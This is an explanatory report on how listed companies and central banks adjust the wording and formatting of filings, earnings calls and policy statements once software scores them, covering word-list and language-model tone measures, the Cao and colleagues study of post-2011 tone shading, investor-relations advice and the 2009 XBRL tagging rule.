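# How companies and central banks change their wording when machines read it

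## How machines came to read company and central-bank text

Listed companies and central banks publish official text on a regular schedule, and investors, lenders and supervisors base decisions on it. People once did all the reading, but software now collects much of this text first and scores it, summarises it or trades on it. A machine reader is any program that does one of these things, from a script that counts negative words to a language model that can answer questions about a whole annual report. Writers who know a program will score their words have a reason to change them. Researchers disagree about how much companies and central banks have changed their wording for this reason, and about how much an outsider can still learn from the text if they have.

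### The texts

A filing is a report that a listed company must submit to its securities regulator. In the United States, the regulator is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the main filings are the 10-K, which most public companies submit once a year, and the 10-Q, which they submit after each of the first three quarters. According to the SEC's guide *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, a 10-K describes the business, its main risks and significant lawsuits. It also contains audited accounts and a section called management's discussion and analysis, in which executives explain the results in their own words. The SEC does not vouch for the report's accuracy, but the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify it, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements. Within those limits, companies have considerable freedom over phrasing, probably most of all in management's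 discussion.

Companies may soon file fewer of these texts. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a rule proposed in May 2026, would let a company file one half-yearly report instead of its three 10-Qs. Quarterly reporting dates from 1970. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026) includes a forecast that many companies would keep releasing quarterly figures, at least at first.

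Earnings calls are voluntary. Each quarter, executives read prepared remarks to investors and then answer analysts' questions. They can draft and rehearse the remarks much more than the answers. Managers can also influence who attends a call, whereas anyone can download a filing. For that reason, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) based their main tests on filings and treated calls as an extension in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, the study that opened this line of research.

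Central banks publish shorter texts with a wider reach. The Federal Reserve's rate-setting body, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), issues a statement after its policy meetings with its interest-rate decision and a few sentences on the economy. The first statement, on February 4, 1994, announced the first rate rise in five years, and the Dow Jones index fell 2.4 percent that day. The committee decides the length and content. Rugaber (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Warsh's gamble* that the first statement under a new chair, Kevin Warsh, had 132 words, down from 341 in April 2026, and left out "forward guidance", meaning hints about the next rate decision. Warsh has since announced that one of the eight meetings in 2027 will have no rate vote and that he expects no statement from it (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*,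 2026).

A central-bank press conference, like an earnings call, opens with a statement and then moves to questions. At the Fed, the chair reads the statement and answers reporters. Ben Bernanke introduced these press conferences after every other meeting, and Jerome Powell extended them to every meeting. The European Central Bank (ECB) president also reads a monetary policy statement before the questions begin.

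Bond traders study central-bank texts because a central bank directly controls only a short-term interest rate. The longer-term rates behind mortgages and business loans depend heavily on what investors expect, and a change of wording can shift those expectations before the bank acts.

### Counting words

The simplest machine reader needs only a list of words. A program strips the tables and tags from a filing, counts how many of the remaining words appear on a list of negative words, and divides by the total. For years the usual choice was a general word list, the Harvard psychological dictionary, which sorts ordinary English words into 77 categories, "negative" among them. In 2011 the finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a finance word list, in a paper with the title *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*

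The ten-word sentence "We recorded a tax liability and the cost of litigation" contains three negative words on the general word list ("tax", "liability" and "cost"), which gives a score of 30 per 100 words. On the finance word list only "litigation" is negative, so the score drops to 10. In everyday speech a liability is a burden or a drawback, but in accounts it is a sum that the company owes, and even healthy companies report some. Counting the word as negative would make every bank look troubled, because banks record customers' deposits as liabilities.

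Real filings score far lower than that sentence. Cao and colleagues examined about 325,000 10-K and 10-Q filings from 2004 to 2016 and found an average of 4.04 negative words per 100 on the general list and 1.63 on the finance list. They left out positive words because earlier research had found them less informative. Loughran and McDonald also supplied lists of legal words ("claimant", "tort"), uncertain words ("approximate", "contingency"), and words that convey weak confidence ("possibly") or strong confidence ("always").

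Counting words takes little computing power, and anyone can check the result by hand. But the word lists are public, so a writer can look up which words to avoid. The method also ignores context, so "losses" in "We expect no further losses" counts against the company.

### Classifying sentences

In 2018 Google developed BERT, a system that represents each word based on the words around it. Some earlier systems represented each word with one fixed set of numbers, whatever the context. *Mapping the Space of Central Bankers' Ideas* (Park, Perez-Cruz and Shin, 2025) gives the example of "bank", which had the same numbers whether it meant a financial institution or the side of a river. BERT uses a mechanism called attention, which gives different weights to the other words in a passage, near or far, when representing the meaning of each word.

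Researchers train such a system to classify tone by giving it sentences that people have labelled positive, negative or neutral, and adjusting it until its labels largely match theirs. FinBERT, a version from 2020, was trained on 10-Ks, call transcripts and analysts' reports. Cao and colleagues ran it over management's discussion in 10-Ks and used the share of negative sentences as the score. A classifier of this kind has at least a chance of labelling "We expect no further losses" correctly, but it is less transparent because nobody can recount the score by hand. It also processes little text beyond the passage it is classifying, so it can still mislabel a sentence whose meaning depends on something forty pages earlier.

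### Reading the whole document

Current language models, such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, learn from very large bodies of text by predicting the next token (a word or part of one). A user can give one a complete 10-K, ask for an amount in a footnote and get it in seconds. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) inserted a specific risk disclosure, such as a settlement payment, into text from the filings of twelve US companies and padded the surrounding text to as much as 128,000 tokens. The main model they tested found the disclosure for all twelve companies even at the full length, though this does not show that the disclosure affected its investment judgment.

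A language model also need not produce a tone score. One investor may ask it for the main risks and another for whatever has changed since last year. A company cannot predict everything users will ask a language model, although it can know a word counter's scoring rule before it drafts.

### How central banks score their own words

Economists who study monetary policy went through much the same sequence, but with a different scale. They call wording "hawkish" if it points to high or rising interest rates, usually to hold inflation down, and "dovish" if it points to low or falling ones. According to the Bundesbank's *Monetary policy communication according to artificial intelligence* (2025), people first read each text and scored it −1 for dovish, 0 for neutral or +1 for hawkish. They understood the context, but they were slow and not always consistent. Lexicons of word pairs came next. In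 these, "inflation" with "rising" is hawkish, and "growth" with "falling" is dovish. A lexicon with only those two pairs would miss "Inflation remains elevated", a sentence in the FOMC's October 2026 statement (reproduced in Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement*, 2026).

Once each sentence has a label, someone has to choose a formula for the whole text. With $H$ hawkish, $D$ dovish and $N$ neutral sentences, the usual one, according to the Bundesbank, leaves the neutral sentences out:

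$$\text{score} = \frac{H - D}{H + D}$$

The Bank of Canada averages over every sentence instead:

$$\text{score} = \frac{H - D}{H + D + N}$$

Both formulas give scores from −1 to +1, but the same text can score very differently on each. A text with four hawkish sentences, one dovish and five neutral scores 0.6 on the first and 0.3 on the second. Adding neutral sentences moves the second score toward zero but does not change the first. Readers therefore cannot compare tone scores from two institutions without knowing how each calculated them.

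The Bank of Canada uses a language model to analyze its own announcements. Its staff tuned the model on examples of the three kinds of wording, then ran it on every press release about the bank's interest-rate decisions from 2002 to 2025. The score tended to rise when the bank was tightening policy and fall when it was easing. Staff also scored the commentaries that bond dealers' economists publish before and after each announcement, and found that the dealers' tone generally shifted toward the bank's. They use such comparisons to see whether markets understood a message as the bank intended.

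The Bundesbank built its own text-reading tool, MILA, on Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. MILA first works out from the ECB's text where inflation stands relative to the 2 percent target. Then, one sentence at a time, it writes a short reason that a person can check and assigns a label. The first step matters because "price pressures are rising" is good news when inflation is below target and bad news when it is above, though it is hawkish in both cases. Across 119 ECB statements and 377 speeches from 2011 to 2024, MILA found a marked hawkish shift in 2022 and 2023, when the ECB was raising rates.

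Some projects discard most of the original wording early. At the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, Park and colleagues assembled 19,742 speeches from more than 100 central banks. They used one language model to reduce each speech to bullet points and a second model to turn each summary into 3,072 numbers. Losing the speaker's phrasing matters little for mapping topics, but it would make the data a poor test of whether anyone had changed their wording.

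### How many machines, and whose

Cao and colleagues roughly estimated how often machines read corporate filings. The SEC publishes filings through an online system, EDGAR, and for some years it also released a log of visitors' requests. The researchers classed an internet address as a machine if it fetched the filings of more than 50 different companies in a day, and added the requests that the log attributed to web crawlers. They counted requests made in the first week after each filing appeared.

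By this measure, machine downloads of 10-K and 10-Q filings rose from 360,861 in 2003 to 165,318,719 in 2016, a more than 450-fold increase. Their share of all downloads rose from 39 to 78 percent over the same period and reached 92 percent in the first half of 2017. These percentages imply that other downloads also grew between 2003 and 2016, from roughly 560,000 to 47 million. Those downloads came from human readers or from programs that accessed too few companies' filings to be counted under the 50-company rule.

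The totals count requests rather than readers. Companies submitted about 30,000 of these filings a year, so the 2016 figure averages more than 5,000 machine requests per filing in its first week. Many of those requests presumably came from machines fetching the same document again, or from programs that stored it and never analysed it. Cao and colleagues treat the number of machine requests as an upper bound on machine reading.

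They also tried to identify the downloaders by matching the busiest addresses to large investors that must report their shareholdings to the SEC. Renaissance Technologies came first, with 536,753 downloads between 2004 and 2016, followed by Two Sigma (515,255), Barclays Capital (377,280), JPMorgan Chase (154,475) and Point72 (104,337). Half of the top ten were quantitative hedge funds, which trade on statistical models, and the others were banks and brokers. Such firms would be expected to feed filings into software, so the list supports using downloads as a proxy for machine reading. But it leaves most of the traffic unexplained. The top twenty made about 2.5 million downloads in thirteen years, equal to about 1.5 percent of the total for 2016 alone. The matching covered only investors that report their holdings, so data vendors, universities and smaller funds may account for much of the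 rest.

The log behind all these figures stops on June 30, 2017, before BERT existed. The SEC's *EDGAR Log File Data Sets* (2015), a web page that the agency has since updated, offers a second series from May 2020 to June 2025. Records for the years between are no longer available, and the newer series lacks some of the information in the older one, so researchers cannot simply extend the 2003–2016 curve to the present.

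The evidence on language models comes from separate studies of how different groups use them. Liu and Liu cite research from 2025 and 2026 in which retail investors asked AI tools about individual companies on a large scale, brokerage analysts adopted the tools for forecasting, and research providers used them in published reports. One of those studies, by Ecker and co-authors, found that aggregate trading moves with the tools' recommendations. Download logs would record little of this activity, because an investor who uploads a 10-K to a chatbot adds at most one ordinary request to the SEC's records, and a fund that buys its filings from a data vendor adds none.

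### Two statistical terms

Studies that link machine readers to wording use the standard deviation, which measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average. For negative words on the finance word list, the average is 1.63 per 100 words and the standard deviation is 0.60. A filing one standard deviation above the average therefore has about 2.2 negative words per 100, or about 60 extra in a text of 10,000 words. That is high but not extreme, since the middle half of all filings lies between 1.19 and 1.98. Researchers like the unit because it puts downloads and word counts on a common scale, but readers need to convert an effect back into word counts to judge whether it matters.

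Difference-in-differences compares how two groups change from before an event to after it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies with many machine downloads used 1.7 negative words per 100 before the finance word list came out and 1.4 afterwards, while companies with few machine downloads went from 1.6 to 1.5. The first group fell by 0.3 and the second by 0.1. Anything that affected all companies alike, such as an economic recovery, should appear in both changes, so the researcher subtracts the second fall from the first and attributes the remaining 0.2 to the list's release.

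The subtraction works only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Cao and colleagues, who used this method to detect a change in wording after 2011, checked that their high-download and low-download groups had moved in parallel up to 2010. This check makes the assumption more believable, but it cannot rule out some other change that affected one group at the same time as the list.

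### Three views of the writers

One view is that companies write to score well with software, dropping words it penalises even when the underlying facts have not changed. A second is that machine readers make disclosure clearer and harder to fake, because companies have reason to present their figures in a form that software can extract and compare. A third is that executives and central bankers manage tone mainly for human audiences, and would choose much the same words if no machine read them.

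## The view that companies write to please the algorithms

When Loughran and McDonald published the finance word list, they said that writers who know how investors use a document are "likely to be circumspect and avoid negative language", but they offered no evidence that companies were doing so. Cao and colleagues looked for that evidence in a study that the *Review of Financial Studies* published in 2023. Their study remains the main support for the view that companies choose words with software in mind.

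### Why shading the tone can pay

Cao and colleagues set out the incentive in a small model of one company's shares. Nobody yet knows the shares' true value, $v$. The company publishes a filing, and a trader's software extracts a signal from it:

$$s = v + \eta_1 + \eta_2$$

Here $\eta_1$ is the tone, and the company chooses its average level, $a$, which is 0 for neutral writing. The last term, $\eta_2$, is random error, because software cannot extract everything cleanly. The trader buys more when the signal $s$ is high. A market maker, the dealer who sets the price, cannot see the signal but sees the total of all orders and raises the price when that total is high. A more positive filing therefore leads to a higher share price.

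Each unit of tone raises the expected price by $\Sigma_0 / 2(\Sigma_0 + \Sigma_\eta)$, where $\Sigma_0$ measures investors' uncertainty about the company's value and $\Sigma_\eta$ measures the extraction error. The company gains $k$ for each unit on the share price. It also pays $c_1 a^2$ in lawsuits and lost reputation, so small exaggerations are cheap and large ones expensive. It does best by raising its tone until one more unit would cost as much as it earns:

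$$a^* = \frac{k\,\Sigma_0}{4c_1(\Sigma_0 + \Sigma_\eta)}$$

Every quantity on the right is positive, so the company always shades its tone upward. If the extraction error stays the same, doubling the benefit of a high share price doubles the shading, and doubling the cost of exaggeration halves it. In a version with many traders, Cao and colleagues found that companies shade more as traders with software replace traders without it, provided many traders already use software.

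A sceptic might reject the assumption by Cao and colleagues that neither the trader nor the market maker fully corrects for the company's shading. The model depends on this, because a trader who knew the formula could subtract $a^*$ from every signal, and the company would gain nothing. The assumption seems reasonable for the first years after a scoring method appears, but less so later. Cao and colleagues accept that investors could eventually revise their software to allow for the shading.

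### The 2011 word list as a test

Cao and colleagues used the 2011 publication of the finance word list because it changed how software scored a filing without changing the company's business. Simply comparing companies with many and few machine readers would prove little. Machine downloads tend to be higher for large companies and for those whose shares trade often, and such companies may write differently for other reasons.

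The measure estimates how much machine reading a company could expect for each filing. It is the natural logarithm of the average number of machine downloads of the company's filings over the previous four quarters. Because it uses only past filings, the wording of the current one cannot affect it. An increase of one standard deviation, or 1.763, means nearly six times as many downloads.

Companies could have known roughly how much machines were reading their filings. The SEC posted its download log every quarter with a six-month delay, and investor-relations staff, who handle a company's dealings with shareholders, have their own sense of who is reading. Cao and colleagues got similar results when they used downloads from a year earlier, to allow for companies getting this information late.

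The general word list served as the comparison. A company with better news to report should use fewer negative words from both lists, whereas a company editing its text to suit the new finance list should cut the words on that list and has no particular reason to cut others. The two counts can diverge because almost three-quarters of the negative words on the general list are not normally negative in finance.

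The regression for filing $j$ by company $i$ at date $t$ is:

$$\text{Neg}_{ijt} = \beta_1(\text{MD}_{ijt} \times \text{Post}_t) + \beta_2\,\text{MD}_{ijt} + \delta\,\text{OD}_{ijt} + \gamma\,\text{Controls}_{i,\text{year}} + \alpha_i + \alpha_{\text{year}} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

- $\text{Neg}$ is the number of negative words per 100. Cao and colleagues ran the regression once with the finance list, once with the general list, and once with the difference between them.
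- $\text{MD}$ is expected machine downloads. Its coefficient, $\beta_2$, gives the relation between downloads and negative words before the finance list came out.
- $\text{Post}$ equals 1 for filings from 2012 onward and 0 for those from 2010 or earlier. The researchers dropped 2011 itself. The coefficient $\beta_1$ therefore measures how far the relation changed afterwards, and it is the number that matters here.
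- $\text{OD}$ is all other downloads. Including it separates machine reading from general interest in the company.
- $\text{Controls}$ stands for eleven company characteristics, among them size, profitability, debt, sales growth, share returns and the number of analysts following the stock.
- $\alpha_i$ absorbs anything permanent about a company, such as a habitually gloomy style. Some versions use one such term per industry instead. $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ absorbs anything that affected all companies in a given year, such as a recession.
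- $\varepsilon$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The word-list regressions use about 158,500 of the 324,607 filings in the full sample (81,075 10-Ks and 243,532 10-Qs), because they leave out 2011 and any filing missing some of the company data.

### What changed after 2011

After 2011, the use of negative words from the finance list fell by an extra 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points for each standard deviation of machine downloads, or roughly a twentieth of its usual level. The use of negative words from the general list rose slightly, and the rise was statistically significant in the version that compares each company with itself.

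At average rates, a 40,000-word filing contains about 650 negative words from the finance list, and the estimated fall is 36 to 44 of those words. The table converts the other results in the same way. The ends of each range in the table come from the version with industry terms and the version with company terms.

| Words counted | Average number in 40,000 words | Change after 2011 for one standard deviation more machine downloads |
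|---|---|---|
| Negative, finance list | 650 | 36 to 44 fewer |
| Negative, general list | 1,615 | 7 to 20 more (only the 20 is statistically significant) |
| Legal | 386 | about 40 fewer |
| Uncertain | 570 | 11 to 15 fewer |
| Weak confidence | 208 | 20 to 24 fewer |
| Strong confidence | 118 | 5 to 6 fewer |

All of these changes are relative. Companies in general were using fewer negative words by then, and those with many machine downloads reduced their use more than the rest.

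A standard deviation also overstates how far apart two similar companies usually are, because much of the spread in downloads comes from how enormously downloads grew over the years. In a separate regression, Cao and colleagues found that the year and a company's characteristics together explained about 92 percent of the variation, which leaves only around a quarter of the original standard deviation. By that rough calculation, two otherwise similar companies filing in the same year would typically differ by about 10 negative words from the finance list in every 40,000 words. An investor reading one filing would not notice that difference, but it might matter to a fund that ranks thousands of companies by score, since small differences can reorder companies near the middle of the ranking.

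The timing of the change supports the view more strongly than its size does. Each year, Cao and colleagues sorted filings by expected machine downloads and compared the top third with the bottom third. They measured how negative the filings were on a finance word list relative to a general one. The two groups moved together until 2011, after which the top third fell relative to the bottom third. In an earlier version of the study, they also compared the top quarter with all other filings and found the same break, which suggests that the companies whose filings are downloaded most account for much of the effect.

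Cao and colleagues think it unlikely that the list happened to appear just as companies were changing their habits anyway, because nobody can predict when a finance paper will be published. The usual wait is about three years, with a standard deviation of 1.8 years. The publication date doesn't mark exactly when companies could start using the list, though, because Loughran and McDonald had put their paper online two years earlier, in 2009. Few people seem to have noticed the paper at first, since other researchers cited it 10 times before 2011 and 243 times by 2013.

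It is harder to show that investors' software was using the list by 2012. Cao and colleagues' examples of industry use, including a paper by the investment firm Man Group, date from 2019 and 2020. Companies may have reacted to what they thought investors were doing, which would still fit the view.

### Which words went

If companies were swapping words, the coefficients indicate that they replaced finance-list words with general-list words. A sentence in the June 2022 draft by Cao and colleagues describes the opposite swap, which contradicts their own estimates. In their earlier version, they reported only that the general-list count showed no negative relation with downloads. That reading is probably safer, because the rise in general-list words is small and is indistinguishable from zero when the regression compares companies within an industry.

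The researchers took the words that are negative on the finance list but not on the general one, and compared their frequency in 2004–2010 with 2012–2016. The ten with the largest falls were "restructuring", "termination", "restatement", "declined", "correction", "misstatement", "terminated", "late", "alleged" and "omitted". Each appeared between 0.15 and 0.35 fewer times per filing. A ranking by percentage, limited to words that had appeared at least once in every two filings, puts "restatement" first and adds "closure", "dismissed" and "inquiry" to the top ten. The falls in that ranking were between 10 and 35 percent.

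These counts cover filings in general, not just those of companies with many machine readers. Some of the words are also easier to avoid than others. A writer can easily change "sales declined" to "sales were lower". But a company that has to correct its published accounts can hardly avoid "restatement", so a fall in that word's use may mean that fewer companies had accounts to correct. Falls in "restructuring" and "closure" may likewise mean that fewer companies were restructuring or closing operations. Falls in "declined" and "late" are more likely to reflect deliberate editing.

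The other word lists add a clue about motive. Loughran and McDonald had reported that share prices responded less favourably to filings with more words expressing uncertainty, weak confidence or strong confidence. After 2011, companies whose filings were often downloaded by machines used fewer of all these words, and fewer legal words. A manager trying to reassure human readers would have an obvious reason to drop "possibly" but much less reason to drop "always", whereas someone working from the published findings would drop both. Strong words fell by only 5 or 6 in a 40,000-word filing, however, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

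### Who adjusts most, and least

According to the model, companies should slant their tone more when they have more to gain from a high share price, and less when exaggeration could lead to legal action. Cao and colleagues tested both predictions using the finance-list count minus the general-list count.

Companies about to raise money have an unusually strong interest in their share price and in lenders' opinion of them. The researchers ranked companies by how much more debt and equity they issued than in the previous year, relative to their assets, and treated the top quarter as this group. For one standard deviation of machine downloads, the relative fall after 2011 was about 72 words in a 40,000-word filing for this group and about 53 for the others. The gap is in the predicted direction, but it is weak evidence. Even on a one-sided test, the more lenient kind, chance alone would produce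 a gap that large about 7 percent of the time.

The result for lawsuit risk was clearer. The fall was about 38 words for the quarter of companies most at risk of being sued and 63 for the rest, a gap that chance would produce less than 3 percent of the time. But the risk measure, a machine-learning prediction, gives every company in an industry the same figure. The test therefore compares industries, and those with a high risk of lawsuits may differ from the others in ways unrelated to caution about wording.

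These comparisons matter because many simpler explanations do not predict them. A general fashion for upbeat prose, for example, would not obviously have been weakest among companies at the greatest risk of being sued. The risk of cheerful wording also explains how filings could stay informative. If there were no risk, every company would use such wording and investors would stop paying attention. Cao and colleagues kept both comparisons in the published version and mentioned them in its abstract. They also report a similar change in wording after BERT came out, which is mainly evidence on whether machine readers were the cause.

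### Training the voice

Software can also score how executives sound. The Japan Times (2021) reported that in late 2020, technology executives spoke positively and played down the risk of a chip shortage, but an audio program rated their voices as highly uncertain. Within months, Volkswagen and Ford were warning of severe shortages. The newspaper cautioned that one case cannot prove such programs accurate, since the executives may have sincerely changed their minds. Executives who hear about the case may still try to sound more confident.

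Cao and colleagues collected recordings of 43,462 earnings calls by 3,290 companies between 2010 and 2016. They used an open-source program to rate how positive (valence) and how excited (arousal) the voice sounds in each call, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The average call scored 0.33 for valence and 0.65 for arousal.

A one-standard-deviation increase in machine downloads was associated with a valence score 0.28 standard deviations higher, or about 0.07 on the scale. The association with arousal was much weaker, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Because good results put executives in a good mood, the researchers also accounted for how far earnings had beaten or missed analysts' forecasts. The estimate for valence barely changed. It also held when they compared calls by the same company, so the result is less likely to be explained by some companies employing more cheerful people.

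The evidence from calls is weaker than that from the word-list study, because no event like the 2011 publication lets researchers compare calls before and after it. There is also no record of who downloads a call, so the researchers had to assume that investors who fetch filings by machine also run software on recordings. Executives may have learned to sound more upbeat for the human analysts on the call, since people may also respond to tone. Venture capitalists, for example, reportedly favour founders with positive, excited voices.

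### What executives and their advisers say they are doing

In IR Impact's *How AI can help you prepare your earnings transcript* (2018), the investor-relations team at the insurer Sun Life Financial described running its call transcripts through a tone analyser. The program flagged much of the text as fearful, which is normal for a business that sells protection against death and illness, so the team also ran competitors' transcripts to learn which words were typical of the industry. The team expected that it might eventually brief managers on words to use or avoid when answering analysts' questions.

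Luke Ellis, then chief executive of Man Group, had coaching to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up and that could affect his company's share price, according to Cao and colleagues. He called this a "game of cat and mouse" and said machines could catch verbal habits that a person would miss. He was in a good position to know, because Man Group's own funds use such software.

The Japan Times reported that George Mussalli, chief investment officer of the fund manager PanAgora, told the head of a biotech company that his fund's software scanned executives' comments for certain words. The executive asked for the list of words to help the company rank higher. Mussalli refused. He said that call transcripts were becoming so well scripted that they were losing value. Slavi Marinov, who ran machine learning at a Man Group fund, doubted that executives could outsmart the algorithms.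 He said that his models learn from data and that in many cases there is no list of words.

Such stories and advice are good evidence that some companies want better scores, but they cannot show how many companies try rewording or whether it works. Advisers who sell the service also have a reason to exaggerate the need for it.

The communications firm FGS Global openly offers clients better sentiment scores on FactSet, a financial data platform. Its guide, *How to Write When a Machine is Listening*, recommends words such as "growth", "improve" and "strengthen", and warns against "challenge", "headwinds" and "uncertainty". It also advises keeping good and bad news well apart. In 2022, Elon Musk praised Tesla's supply-chain team while describing years of "supply chain hell". In the guide's revision, Musk gives the praise and the finance chief describes the problems.

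Another of its rewrites gives human readers less information. The original passage attributed weak demand to inflation, rising interest rates and low consumer confidence, but the new one mentions only "the current economic climate". It also keeps the phrase "Despite these challenges", even though the guide has just advised clients to avoid the word "challenge".

By mid-2026 such advice had become very specific. IR Impact's *Anatomy of the modern earnings call* tells executives not to repeat an analyst's negative wording or end an answer on uncertainty. It also advises staff to count, before a call, how often words like "pressure" and "softness" appear across all the planned answers. Two employees of Alexandria Technology, which sells sentiment analysis to investors and companies, wrote the article. It cites the finance word list as a reason to avoid uncertain language, although Loughran and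 McDonald list uncertain words separately from negative ones.

Some of the before-and-after answers in the article's table disclose different facts, although the article says that each pair discloses the same ones. In one pair, a statement that demand had weakened becomes "demand across our core business stayed resilient". An investor could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the two. In another, "We are disappointed with the quarter" becomes a statement that the quarter "developed differently than expected", which could also describe an unusually good quarter.

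Lawyers have been more careful. In *Earnings Releases* (September 2025), Jenkins told readers of a website for securities lawyers that investors were using AI to measure optimism and hedging and to flag phrases such as "macroeconomic uncertainty". He thought companies were probably already drafting their releases with this in mind, but he inferred this from colleagues' posts and had not compared any releases.

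One of those colleagues was Broc Romanek of the law firm Cooley. In *10 AI-Friendly Drafting Pointers for Earnings Release Drafters*, he warns that AI can detect generic hedges such as "may", "could" and "possibly". He recommends replacing them with detail, so that a company that expects growth to continue gives a percentage range, a year and the reasons. This would lower the count of weak words and tell investors more. He also suggests monitoring how AI-driven platforms rate a company's disclosures, and he advises executives to stay "human and honest" on calls, because investors use AI to look for evasion.

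Much of the remaining advice is about layout and consistent terms. DFIN (2026), a filing-services company, tells clients to stop alternating between "Adjusted EBITDA" and "Adj. EBITDA" (a measure of profit) because the variation can cause errors in AI summaries. Companies that follow this advice are also writing for machines, but the change seems unlikely to mislead anyone.

The most direct recent claim that companies have acted on these incentives comes from Keren Bar-Hava, an accounting researcher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *Is AI Coming for your MD&A?* (Lynn, 2025) reports that she examined 108 management discussions by 27 leading US companies from 2021 to 2024. Their tone grew steadily more positive, even where results worsened. "Growth" and "resilient" became more common, "might" and "could" became rarer, and the most positive reports often came from the worst performers.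 Bar-Hava attributes this to "AI-induced disclosure pressure," in which companies fear that software will flag vague language, rate them below more confident competitors, or spread one clumsy sentence through news summaries.

Her findings fit the view, but they could also have arisen without machine readers. Companies with poor results have always had a reason to sound hopeful, and the study has no comparison group with fewer machine readers. In a later post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (2025), she acknowledged that her first study didn't measure how far companies had tailored their text to machines. She has since proposed a measure. *Writing MD&A for Robots* (2025) describes it as a score from 0 to 5, with higher scores for measurable language, keywords, structured formatting, an impersonal style and a consistent tone. A careful writer could score well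 on most of these without considering algorithms.

Lynn, a securities lawyer, was uneasy about the prospect of companies using AI to write disclosures for other AI to analyse. He expected only plaintiffs' lawyers and the SEC's enforcement staff to welcome it. He also relayed a warning from Kevin LaCroix, another legal commentator, that a board whose company uses AI to improve its score must make sure the text still matches the facts.

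## The view that machine readers make disclosure clearer and harder to fake

Some writing for machines doesn't make a company look better. A company that uses one name for each measure, as DFIN advises, makes its filing easier for software to process and probably for people to read too. Supporters of this view think such improvements matter more than any polishing of tone. They argue that companies could once get away with long or tangled filings because few investors had the resources to read them closely. Now that software makes close reading easy, they say, a company that explains itself well gets credit for it, and one with bad news finds it harder to hide.

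### Why cheaper reading might discipline companies

Reading a filing takes time and skill. *Disclosure Processing Costs, Investors’ Information Choice, and Equity Market Outcomes* (Blankespoor, deHaan and Marinovic, 2019) treats it as something investors choose to do because they expect some return. An investor who never reaches a footnote on page 90 will not notice that a figure is missing from it. Simple theories of disclosure leave out the effort of reading. In those theories, a company gains nothing by withholding a figure, because investors notice the omission, assume the worst and mark down the shares.

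Blankespoor (2019) predicted in *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* that companies would disclose more if filings became easier for investors to process, because more investors would reward detail and notice gaps. Comparisons between companies add to the pressure. *The Impact of Investor Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (2012), an early draft of the study, describes how analysts praised General Electric for putting more detail in its footnotes and challenged other companies to do the same.

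The reasoning should extend to tangled prose. Confusing text protects a company only while untangling it costs readers more than they expect to gain.

### Filings that software can take apart

If companies care about being easy to process, those with many machine readers should format their filings accordingly. Cao and colleagues tested this with an index of machine readability that has five components:

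- Table extraction is how easily a program can separate tables from the surrounding text.
- Number extraction is how easily it can pull figures out of the text.
- Table format covers whether a table has headings and clear breaks between rows and cells, so that a program can tell what each figure refers to.
- Self-containedness is whether the filing includes all the information needed, without relying on outside exhibits.
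- Standard characters is the share of characters that belong to ASCII, a basic set that nearly all software recognises.

The researchers expressed each component in standard deviations from its average, then took the mean of the five. A filing one standard deviation above average on two components and average on the rest scores 0.4. They left out features that might also help a person, such as whether the document has separate sections.

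When expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, machine readability was 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations higher, and all five of its components were higher too. Other downloads, which include those by humans, had no detectable link with machine readability. That contrast is the best reason to think companies were formatting for software and not just tidying up for a larger audience. But similar companies whose machine downloads differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation, as in the word-list study, would differ in machine readability by only about 0.05 standard deviations.

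Two further tests make it less likely that the link runs the other way, with easily processed filings attracting more machine downloads. Companies tend to improve their formatting in occasional upgrades, so Cao and colleagues looked for jumps in machine readability of at least one standard deviation over the previous year. These jumps were more common when machine downloads had grown beforehand. The researchers also measured the share of working-age people with information-technology degrees in the states where each company's investors have their headquarters, which a company has little control over. A share one standard deviation higher went with machine readability 0.12 standard deviations higher. This test is not conclusive, because investors in states with more of these graduates may favour different kinds of companies.

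Average machine readability rose steeply until 2008 and levelled off around 2011, so most of the improvement came before American regulators required companies to label their figures for software.

### The 2009 tagging rule

That requirement came in the SEC's *Interactive Data to Improve Financial Reporting* (2009), a rule meant to make financial information easier for investors to analyse and to help automate filing. Companies had to submit their financial statements in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), in which each figure has a machine-readable tag. A tag might identify a number as total liabilities, in US dollars, on December 31, 2010. XBRL can also record that total liabilities equal current plus non-current liabilities, so a program can check the sum.

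The SEC phased the rule in by company size. Companies with more than $5 billion of publicly held shares began with periods ending on or after June 15, 2009. Other large companies followed a year later, and the rest in 2011. In its first year under the rule, a company could tag each footnote as a single block, but from the second year it had to tag every number in the footnotes separately.

Blankespoor used the rule as a test because it made figures easier to process without requiring companies to disclose more of them. Footnotes were a good place to look for a response because they are laborious to read and companies have some freedom over how much detail to include. For example, a footnote listing each loan, its interest rate and its due date can show that half of a company's debt falls due next spring, which a ratio of debt to assets does not show.

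Blankespoor found that companies put more numbers in their footnotes once they had to tag each one. In the 2012 draft, which uses 13,969 annual reports for fiscal years 2006 to 2010, the first companies to tag in detail added about 135 numbers each, or 7 percent of their average of 1,825. A simple comparison showed no significant increase among companies that had not yet started detailed tagging. The published figures may differ from those in the draft.

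Companies with complicated businesses or unpredictable earnings added about 160 numbers, twice as many as simpler ones. Companies with fewer analysts and institutional shareholders added about 180, against 90 for those with more. This fits the theory, since professionals were presumably already digging through the footnotes of closely followed companies, so making them easier to read changed less.

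Accounting rules on derivatives and other financial instruments also changed in these years, which could have added numbers to footnotes. After allowing for how often the footnotes mentioned such instruments, Blankespoor still found an increase of about 112 numbers relative to other companies. Company size is harder to account for, because the early taggers had publicly held shares worth $18.9 billion on average, against $1 billion for the comparison group, and the result weakened when Blankespoor compared companies closer in size. The published version uses matched companies as controls and reaches the same conclusion.

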